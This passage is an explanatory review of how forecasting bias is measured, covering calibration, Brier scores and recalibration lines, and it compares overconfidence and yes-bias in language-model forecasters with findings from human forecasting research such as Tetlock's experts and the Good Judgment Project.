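# Forecasting biases of AI systems compared with those of people

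## How forecasting bias is defined and measured

Judgemental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the available evidence, such as news reports, precedents and expert opinion, instead of running a statistical model on a series of numbers. People have long made such forecasts for governments and investors, and psychologists have studied their errors extensively. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make these forecasts too, and the best do it well. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported a system whose scores on ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people selected for their top records in forecasting tournaments.

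A forecaster with a good average score still makes errors. Some are random, but others, called biases, lean the same way on question after question. The distinction matters because anyone who knows which way a forecaster leans can correct the next forecast before the outcome is known, while random error shrinks mainly through averaging. Testing whether language models share people's biases requires knowing where a model's forecast comes from and which measurements can distinguish bias from random error.

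### From training text to a stated probability

A language model is first trained to predict text. The developer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, given the tokens before it. Post-training, which partly uses people's ratings of answers, then trains the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model contains little or no information about later events.

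A language model needs news to learn about events after its training data ends. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a complete prompt on whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The prompt contains the date of the forecast (3 December 2025), the rules for what counts (a unilateral pause in the fighting does not), summaries of ten dated news articles, and an instruction to reason and then write one number between 0 and 1. The forecast is that number, which the model writes as text like the rest of its answer.

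Other systems let the model look for its own evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and runs the searches it writes. After each search, the model writes a new summary of the evidence and a new probability, for at most ten steps. One test question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming that January. In one run, the probability started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 on evidence that attempts at renaming usually fail, and rose to 0.65 after the agent found the executive order and a changed label on Google Maps. It stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches. In the last round of reasoning, the model gave weight to a point already in its notes, that WorldAtlas uses static map images that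 take years to update, and it submitted 0.28. WorldAtlas did not display the new name by the deadline. Four other runs with the same question and instructions did not take the static maps into account, and the average of the five forecasts was 0.57.

The forecast that a study scores may also reflect additional processing steps. In Alur and colleagues' system, several agents research a question separately, a supervising agent runs extra searches where they disagree, and a fixed formula then shifts the result. Murphy's program limits submitted forecasts to between 0.02 and 0.98, and for questions from prediction markets it shows the model the current market price. A bias in the final forecast could therefore come from the model, the articles it received, the market price or the formula, and only a study that varies these separately can identify the source.

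Some researchers also measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns internally to the tokens of its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy stated ones, or the reverse. Post-training is a large part of the reason. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models (models before post-training), even quite small ones, nearly always had reliable probabilities on question answering, provided that they answered without first reasoning step by step. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) put 22,267 factual queries to models before and after post-training. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between token probability and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264, nearly all of it through overconfidence. The forecasting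 systems above use the probability that the model states in words, which is the more reliable of the two for post-trained models, according to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

The 0.264 can't be assumed to apply to forecasts of the future. Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training causes nearly the opposite fault in those forecasts by making models hedge their stated probabilities towards 0.5, so that an event with a true chance of 0.85 might get 0.6. Both can be true, because the 0.264 comes from token probabilities on facts, while the hedging concerns written probabilities on future events.

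### Scoring a set of forecasts

Good probability forecasts have both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. A forecaster can have either property without the other. For example, someone who answers every question with the overall share of events that happen is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

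The most common single score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. But scores depend heavily on the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that someone who always gives the correct base rate r can expect a score of r × (1 − r), which is 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better.

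Expected calibration error isolates the calibration part. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of them, and averages the gap in each bin between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened, weighting by the number of forecasts n in the bin:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | share that happened in bin b − mean forecast in bin b |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two weaknesses of measuring calibration with bins: the result depends on how one draws the bins, and the estimate is statistically biased. The bias is easy to see in small bins. If a bin holds ten events that each have a true chance of 50%, and a forecaster correctly says 50% for all of them, the share that happen will still differ from the forecast by 12 percentage points on average, from luck alone.

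A useless forecast can also have a low calibration error. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question for each on whether he will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance yields a calibration error of exactly zero. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest, which yields a calibration error of about 0.01. The informed forecast has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

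The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so adding ten percentage points to every forecast leaves it unchanged.

Scores with the same name can measure different things, so their definitions need checking before any comparison. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) reports a "Brier score" for older and smaller models that replaces the outcome, 1 or 0, with a confidence value. The paper computes this value from the last probability that the crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave to the correct answer, and it takes the models' confidence from token probabilities. A low score therefore means that a model's confidence is close to the crowd-derived value,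 so these scores are not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

### The recalibration line

None of these scores gives the direction of an error. The Brier score squares the gap and the calibration error takes its absolute value, and both operations throw away the sign. What researchers use to recover it is a straight line on the scale of log odds. The log odds of a probability, logit(p), is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p): 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80%, 2.94 for 95%, and the same numbers with a minus sign for 20% and 5%. The line is

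logit(q) = a × logit(p) + b

where p is the forecast and q is how often events with that forecast happen. In practice the analyst fits it by logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts. With slope a = 1 and intercept b = 0, forecasts and frequencies agree. A slope below 1 means overconfidence, forecasts more extreme than the outcomes warrant, because the true log odds are only a fraction of the stated ones. A slope above 1 means underconfidence, forecasts closer to 50% than they should be. A non-zero intercept indicates directional bias, with a negative sign when the forecasts run too high and a positive sign when they run too low.

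Statisticians apply the same line to very different forecasters. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, recommend it for medical risk models. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits it to prediction market prices, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits it to people's judgments of whether a cell is a blast, an immature blood cell. This makes it a good common measure for people and models, though papers use different letters for its slope and intercept. Using the fitted line to change forecasts is called Platt scaling, but here we use it only to measure them.

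Suppose half the questions in a set resolve "yes" 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Three forecasters can all tell the two halves apart, but they differ in the probabilities they assign to them.

| Forecasts for the two halves | Average forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Slope a | Intercept b | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 50% | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0 | overconfidence |
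| 35% and 65% | 50% | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 2.24 | 0 | underconfidence |
| 35% and 95% | 65% | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.78 | −0.90 | yes-bias |

Every forecast in the table misses the true frequency by 15 percentage points, so all three forecasters have a calibration error of 0.15. They also have the same Brier score. On the less likely half of the questions, a forecast of 5% scores 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825, and so does a forecast of 35%. Someone who stated the exact frequencies would score 0.16, so poor calibration adds 0.0225 to each forecaster's score. All three have an AUC of 0.80 because they rank the questions identically.

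The slopes differ widely. For the 5/95 forecaster, stated log odds of 2.94 correspond to true log odds of 1.39, so the slope is 1.39/2.94 = 0.47. For the 35/65 forecaster, the stated log odds are only 0.62, so the slope is 1.39/0.62 = 2.24. The 35/95 forecaster's slope has to be calculated from both ends of the line, which runs from stated log odds of −0.62 and true log odds of −1.39 to a stated 2.94 and a true 1.39. The slope is 2.77/3.56 = 0.78, and the intercept is 1.39 − 0.78 × 2.94 = −0.90. With this intercept, when the forecaster gives 50%, the real frequency on the line is about 29%.

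The forecaster's only fault is a lean towards yes, but the slope is 0.78 because 15 points count for more near the ends of the log-odds scale than in the middle. The overshoot from 80% to 95% is therefore larger on that scale than the one from 20% to 35%. Because a lean can affect the slope as well as the intercept, some studies measure the average lean with the slope held at 1, as *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does. For the 35/95 forecaster, the intercept then becomes −1.16.

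The choice between a free slope and a slope fixed at 1 matters most when the answer to most questions is no, as tends to be the case in forecasting. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, only 28.5% of events happened. Consider equal numbers of events that happen 10% and 30% of the time, and a forecaster who gives them probabilities of 5% and 35%. The average forecast equals the average outcome, 20%, so there is no directional bias. A line fitted with a free slope has a slope of 0.58 and an intercept of −0.49, which could be mistaken for a bias toward yes. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is exactly zero. To interpret a reported intercept, a reader needs to know whether the slope was free or fixed, and to compare the average forecast with the average outcome as well.

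Correcting forecasts in the wrong direction makes them worse. Each forecaster in the table could reach a Brier score of 0.16 by applying their own line. If the 35/65 forecaster applied the 5/95 forecaster's line instead, the forecasts would move toward 50%, to about 43% and 57%, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.1825 to 0.212.

Many machine-learning studies of calibration measure confidence in the chosen answer, which never falls below 50% on a yes/no question, rather than the probability given to the event. This can completely hide a yes-bias. Measured this way, the 35/95 forecaster answers no with 65% confidence on half of the questions and yes with 95% confidence on the other half. The answers are right 80% of the time in each half, so average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, and the averages don't show the 15-point lean towards yes.

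A handful of near-certain forecasts can determine the slope of the line, because log odds grow without bound near 0 and 1. In log odds, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 for this reason. Van Calster and colleagues add that a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 do not guarantee good calibration everywhere, because the true relation may be a curve. For drawing that curve precisely, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 events that happened and 200 that did not, and they accept slope and intercept alone for smaller sets. Murphy's test would count as a smaller set, since its 200 market questions are half the suggested total.

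### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to explain why one group of forecasters beats another. It splits the difference between the groups into bias, information and noise. In their example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A person who knows nothing else should say 25%. A person who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and the model counts this variation as information because it is correlated with the outcome. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is too high on average, and the model counts this error as bias. Someone who has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also says 0% or 50%. These forecasts average the correct 25%, but the model counts their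 variation as noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

For real events, the model replaces the coins with an imaginary running total of every signal that bears on the question, and the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of that total. Bias is how far the readings are, on average, above or below the true total. Information is how strongly the readings move with the true total (their covariance), and noise is the remaining variation. Fitting the model requires assuming that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, because a forecaster who knew of these faults and corrected for them perfectly would make the same forecasts as someone with less information and no such faults.

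"Bias" in this model means only directional bias, and overconfidence is not measured separately. For the person with the unrelated coin, two heads come up 25% of the time whether the forecast is 0% or 50%. These forecasts are too extreme and would look like overconfidence on a calibration plot, so noise alone can push the slope below 1. Conversely, if a forecaster exaggerates every signal by the same factor, the definitions count part of the extra spread as noise, although none of it is random. If a forecaster systematically understates every signal, the definitions treat this as a lack of information. A slope of 0.8 alone doesn't show whether a language model habitually exaggerates, which a formula can correct, or gives unstable forecasts, which averaging several runs would help more.

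The model also needs a fixed meaning for "yes". Satopää and colleagues rescored their questions so that yes always meant a change from the status quo, so their bias parameter measures a tendency to expect too much or too little change. A language model has yes-bias if it favours whatever outcome the question names. If every question in a test asks whether something will change, yes-bias and expecting too much change produce identical forecasts. To distinguish them, the test must also include questions that ask whether things will stay the same.

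Decomposing the tournament data suggested that most of the improvement studied in people came from lower noise. Turtel and colleagues have since applied the same decomposition to language models trained under different scoring rules.

### Why one event cannot show a bias

Murphy's agent put the chance of the WorldAtlas change at 0.57 on average, and the change did not happen. A yes-bias would explain that miss, but so would random noise, or an unbiased system overlooking the static maps. A perfectly calibrated system would also produce such misses, since events with a probability of 57% fail to happen 43% of the time. The single outcome gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others, and Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in forecasts of one event "difficult, arguably impossible".

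Rerunning a question is easy with an AI system and shows how much its forecasts vary on a single event. The five WorldAtlas runs, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.20. Not all of that variation was noise in the strict sense, because the run that ended at 0.28 had picked up something true. A thousand more runs would give a precise estimate of the system's average forecast, but there would still be only one outcome to compare it with.

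The comparison is possible with many independent events. In sets of 100 questions like those in the table, the share that come true varies by chance by about 4 points from one set to the next, so the 15-point lean of the 35/95 forecaster would stand out. It would take around 700 questions for a 3-point lean to be twice as large as the chance variation.

A question set often has fewer independent events than questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a test set in September 2024 with many questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner will look brilliant or badly overconfident across the whole set based on that one result. Similarly, the 100 questions about cardinals all depend on one conclave. Murphy's 200 questions about data series yield 591 outcomes because each series is scored at several dates.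 For some comparisons, Murphy resamples whole questions instead of single outcomes to avoid overstating the evidence.

The events also have to be unknown to the model. Waiting for real outcomes takes months, so researchers often backtest, which means posing questions about the recent past and trying to restrict the model to what it could have known at the time. Information about the outcome can still reach the model, and this leakage is hard to stop. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was November. It then gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, though they concede that it might have guessed from earlier reports. *WorldReasoner* (2026) calls the cutoff a coarse proxy for what a model has absorbed and excludes, for each model, any question that opened before that model's cutoff. Search engines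 also leak outcomes by returning pages that have been updated but still carry an old date. An audit of Murphy's system flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained after several layers of filtering. Leakage makes bold forecasts come true more often than they would without it, which raises the slope and can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

The choice of past questions can also make a forecaster appear biased towards yes or no. News articles cover things that happened more than things that didn't, so questions written from them afterwards resolve yes more often than questions asked in advance. A forecaster who is well calibrated on live questions will therefore seem to lean towards no on these. Including only questions that have resolved by a certain date can have the opposite effect. For example, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to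 100 could be included in a 2025 test set only because she had already died. Had she lived, the question would have stayed open until 2026.

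## Human forecasters: their biases and the attempts to correct them

Overconfidence is the fault that psychologists have measured most thoroughly in human forecasts. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that the word covers. Overestimation means believing that one did better than one did, such as expecting eight right answers on a quiz and getting six. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among other people. Overprecision means being too sure of what is true, for instance by giving 90% ranges that contain the right answer only half the time.

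These errors often go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks the reverse happens. Overprecision is more persistent than either error. It also matters most for forecasting, because overprecise forecasters give ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are too extreme for what they know. People who wrongly believe they forecast better than their colleagues can still be perfectly calibrated.

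### Political experts, finance chiefs and economists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Collins describes the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the results, reporting that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. A review of earlier studies, most of which did not involve forecasts, had put the usual gap at 9 percentage points.

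Overconfidence varied widely around Tetlock's average. Experts forecasting long-term outcomes in their own field were overconfident by more than 20 points, while people forecasting short-term outcomes outside their field were overconfident by about 3. The two groups differ in both horizon and expertise, so these two figures can't show which caused the greater overconfidence. Experts were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their field.

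Finance chiefs tend to give forecast ranges that are too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the return, but only 36% of the ranges did. When markets were turbulent, they lowered the bottom of the range, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms.

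A directional bias, such as optimism about shares, could also make returns fall outside the ranges, but the widths suggest that it isn't needed to explain the result. *Overconfident CFOs*, McGraw Hill's textbook summary of the research, compares a stated range of 14.5% with a spread of 42.2% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, ranges about a third as wide as they should be will contain 34% of outcomes, close to the 36% observed.

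*The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up that tracked finance chiefs over time, found that they widen their forecast ranges after the market lands outside them, but not enough. The paper explains this slow progress with a model of Bayesian learning, in which people revise their beliefs in proportion to how uncertain they are. Someone who starts out much too certain gives each miss little weight and so remains too certain.

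Professional economic forecasters are also overconfident. Campbell and Moore, at the University of California, Berkeley, examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions about the American economy since 1968. The forecasters had 53% confidence in their accuracy but were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. There was little evidence of optimism, according to the abstract in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, so the forecasts had hardly any directional bias.

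How well forecasters judge their own uncertainty also seems to depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the uncertainty that forecasters in the same survey state with their later errors. They reported on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the two roughly match for short-run forecasts but not for horizons longer than one year.

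### Weather and tournament forecasters

Overconfidence of this size can be avoided. Meteorologists forecasting the chance of rain for the next day are the standard example of good calibration. They work under unusually favorable conditions, since they learn the outcome within a day, nobody disputes whether it rained, and they face the same kind of question again the next morning.

Political forecasting can come close to this standard. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university teams forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that after two years IARPA stopped funding the other four. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made in the project's first three years. The 344 questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state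 by 30 September 2011. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it tried to exclude events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance.

On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by 2.1 points, compared with 12 for Tetlock's experts. Hard questions usually produce more overconfidence than easy ones, so the selection of questions should have made the volunteers more overconfident. Their confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached.

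Much of the remaining error came from claims of certainty. Volunteers were 100% sure in 7.8% of forecasts, but these came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made with 95% confidence. If every forecast counts equally, the claims of certainty account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points. The most confident forecasts did worst when people made them early in the period a question was open.

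The same people underrated their expertise relative to other forecasters. In the second year, they placed themselves in one of five equal bands of expertise on each question. Their ratings should have averaged 3, but they averaged 2.44. Moore and Healy describe this pattern for hard tasks, where people are overconfident in their answers but underestimate how they rank against others.

Moore and colleagues measured confidence in the most likely outcome, so the small gap does not rule out a bias towards yes or no. The volunteers were also unusual. About a quarter had doctorates, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

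The volunteers saw their Brier scores regularly, as weather forecasters see the weather. Moore and colleagues suspect that this feedback improved calibration, but every volunteer received it, so they had no comparison group. Their other results count somewhat against the idea, since calibration was good from the outset and people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. The economists in the professional survey also received regular feedback and remained badly overconfident. Choice of volunteers, public scoring, short horizons and question format could each explain part of the difference.

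### Why the average of a group is underconfident

Although the volunteers were slightly overconfident as individuals, the average of their forecasts was too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains how both can be true.

The main reason is that people hold different information. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it, and two analysts each find one independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. A calibrated analyst would say 80% or 20%, but these two are overconfident and say 88% or 12%.

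When both clues point to yes, the average forecast is 88%, but the true chance is 94%, because each clue multiplies the odds by 4 and together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1. When the clues conflict, the average forecast and the true chance are both 50%. The average is therefore often too cautious and never too extreme, although each analyst alone is overconfident. The slope of the recalibration line is 0.70 for each analyst and 1.39 for their average.

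The result depends on the analysts having different clues and not exaggerating too much. If both had read the same article, the true chance would be 80% whenever they said 88%, and averaging would not reduce their overconfidence. If they had said 97%, their average would have been too extreme even with separate clues.

A group's combined forecast can express too much doubt even when none of its members has made a mistake. As Baron and colleagues put it, a person who says 60% may be expressing reasonable doubt about what they have not seen. The group should have less doubt because its members have seen more between them.

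The other reason is that a forecast near either end of the probability scale can err further in one direction than in the other. Suppose the best possible forecast is 95%, and three people make errors of −2, 0 and +2 in log odds, giving forecasts of 72%, 95% and 99.3%. Their errors cancel out in log odds, but the average of the three probabilities is only 89%. The median, the middle forecast, is still 95%.

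Comparing means with medians helps separate the two causes, because the scale effect pulls down only the mean, while missing information affects both. Baron and colleagues did this with 80 two-outcome questions from the first tournament year. They multiplied the log odds of the combined forecast by a constant a and looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score. This constant is the slope of the recalibration line when the intercept is held at zero.

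| Self-rated expertise | Combined by | Best slope a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher | median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower | mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower | median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

All four slopes are well above 1. With a slope of 2.43, an average forecast of 70% becomes 89%. The medians need less correction than the means, but still a good deal, as the explanation based on missing information predicts. Forecasts from people who rated themselves less expert need more correction, presumably because these people hedged more. After correction, their mean forecast scored better than the experts' mean forecast.

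Baron and colleagues chose each slope using the same 80 questions on which they scored it, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller. But the slopes hardly changed when they left out one question at a time. They also mention other data in which the best slope was below 1, presumably because people's forecasts were already much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to make an average less extreme instead of more extreme.

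Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. This fits the example of the two analysts, in which the average of two 88% forecasts is still 88%, and a further step is needed to reach the 94% that the two clues jointly support.

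### Training people to forecast

Attempts to train people out of overconfidence used to give modest results. One of the most ambitious, in 1980, gave participants 45 minutes of instruction on calibration followed by 22 one-hour test sessions. Another study used six two-hour sessions. According to Moore and colleagues, participants in both studies improved somewhat, but the improvement faded over time and carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

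The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive an hour of online training or none, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. The training taught people to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened in the past), average several opinions, use statistical models where they fit, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a quiz on which people stated their confidence and then saw how they had done.

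| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

For people working alone, training cut overconfidence by about half, mostly by lowering their confidence. The effect lasted the whole forecasting year of about nine months, on questions that nobody had seen during training. It held up better than in the older studies, though the volunteers kept forecasting and receiving scores throughout, which may have helped them remember the lessons.

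People with probability training were also more accurate. Over four tournament years, their Brier scores were better than those of untrained people by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. A 10% improvement would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. These comparisons include only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Training may have affected who stayed, so random assignment doesn't fully protect against other differences between the groups.

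It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used when explaining a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes and base rates were more accurate, while the lessons on political science showed no benefit. But they chose when to use each principle, and base rates may be easier to find for easier questions.

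Another reason for doubt is that a different course worked about as well in the first year. Some volunteers were taught to use scenarios, challenging their assumptions and working through the best and worst cases. This improved their Brier scores by 11%, indistinguishable from the 10% for probability training. Both courses may have taught something useful, or an hour of any sensible instruction may make people take more care. Trained volunteers also updated their forecasts more often that year, which explained a small part of their advantage.

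### Games, considering the opposite and better questions

Other researchers have tried to reduce biases directly. In each of two experiments in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested people before and after they played a computer game or watched an instructional video about three biases. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), blindness to one's own biases, and explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen), judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does.

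In the second experiment, the game reduced the biases by about 32% immediately and by 24% at least two months later, according to the university's release on Medical Xpress, *Video games can improve decision-making* (2016). The video reduced them by 25% and 19%. Morewedge and colleagues attribute the game's advantage to practice with personal feedback, which the video did not provide. Participants also improved on kinds of problems that neither the game nor the video had taught. But these percentages are reductions in a score on bias tests, and someone who resists anchoring on a test may still give poor probabilities for next year's elections.

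Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether such training affects decisions when nobody mentions bias. Business students solved a case for a course, and played the game against confirmation bias either before or after it, without knowing the two were connected. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports that those who had already played were more likely to choose the best solution. This is encouraging evidence that the training transfers, but it comes from one field experiment with one case, and the students made a decision rather than a probability forecast.

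Just telling people about a bias seems to help least. Techniques that give people a procedure to follow have a better record. The best known is considering the opposite, in which people look for reasons their first answer could be wrong. The scenario course was the tournament's nearest equivalent, but it also taught several other things, so its 11% can't be credited to this one technique.

Changing how the question is asked can also reduce overconfidence. In one procedure, experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. In a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges obtained this way contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 points, which was substantially less than earlier studies had found.

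Another approach is to have people spread their probability over every possible outcome, as the tournament's website did. Hu and Simmons (2019) quote earlier claims that this sometimes "completely eliminates overprecision". But economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also give probabilities over a set of ranges and are still overconfident, so the format is not enough by itself. One explanation, from Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, is that people know they may be wrong about the centre of the distribution but don't know how to turn this doubt into a wider spread.

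### Teams, selection and the role of noise

Working in a team affected the tournament forecasts differently from training. Untrained forecasters in teams were slightly more confident than those working alone (65.8% against 64.9%), but the gain in accuracy was larger (62.9% against 60.7%). Teamwork without training lowered overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasters with both training and a team were overconfident by 0.7 points, clearly less than those with neither.

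Earlier research gave reasons to expect teamwork to make forecasts worse, because discussion can push a group towards its most confident member. Moore and colleagues suggest that their teams avoided this because the members were strangers who met only online, had no other work to do together and did not need to get along. If that is right, a committee of colleagues should not expect the same benefit.

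Selection also contributed to the project's success. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list talent identification as one of five sources of its accuracy, along with training, teams, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts. Each year the project named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and put them to work together. Their results improved the following year, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their records had been mostly luck. Selection does not correct anyone's bias, and an organisation needs a long record of scored forecasts to select this way.

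Training, teaming and selection could each improve forecasts by reducing bias, adding information or reducing noise. When Satopää and colleagues applied their statistical model to the tournament data, they found that noise reduction contributed to all three improvements, and more than they had expected. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a reader's summary of the paper, training reduced noise a little and teaming reduced it a great deal, both at every forecast horizon. Teaming also added information to short-term forecasts and reduced bias in long-term ones. Superforecasters had broadly the same advantages as teams.

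The training warned people about overconfidence and measurably reduced it, while Satopää and colleagues' model indicates that it worked by reducing noise. These findings are compatible because the model has no separate measure of overconfidence and counts part of it as noise. A volunteer who learns to say 85% instead of 100% is less overconfident on Moore and colleagues' measure and can appear less noisy on Satopää and colleagues' measure. The model's result is therefore not evidence that overconfidence was unimportant or that training failed to reduce it.

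## Model forecasts scored against what happened

The first large tests of chatbots as forecasters, in 2024, found two faults. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) pooled the forecasts of 12 models and found a yes-bias, with an average forecast above 50% although yes and no outcomes were almost evenly split. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) found that a system built on GPT-4 was too cautious, giving middling probabilities when ones close to 0% or 100% would have been right.

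The evidence for the yes-bias came from about 30 questions, whereas Halawi and colleagues used about 900. With 30 independent questions at even odds, the share that resolve yes typically varies by about 9 points by chance, so a lean of that size in one set is weak evidence of a consistent bias. GPT-4 was too cautious, but older models had the opposite fault. Lu (2025) reports in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that models of GPT-3's level favoured very high and very low probabilities, and scored worse than someone who always says 50%.

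Yuan and colleagues tested small and mostly older models, from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, on between 145 and 401 yes/no questions each. They scored calibration against the crowd's forecasts instead of the outcomes, but their accuracy figures may indicate bias. OLMo-7B got 21% of 188 questions right before post-training and 65% after it. Guessing would get about half right, so at 21% the model must have either leaned strongly towards the wrong answer or often failed to give a usable one. Both versions have the same knowledge cutoff, so newer information can't explain the difference.

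### Overconfidence about likely events

Lu scored 12 models on 464 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second half of 2024. For each question, a news service supplied summaries of about 30 articles. The model considered what could move the forecast up or down, then gave a range and finally a probability. Lu ran every question five times and averaged the results. On average, the questions resolved 38 days after the forecast.

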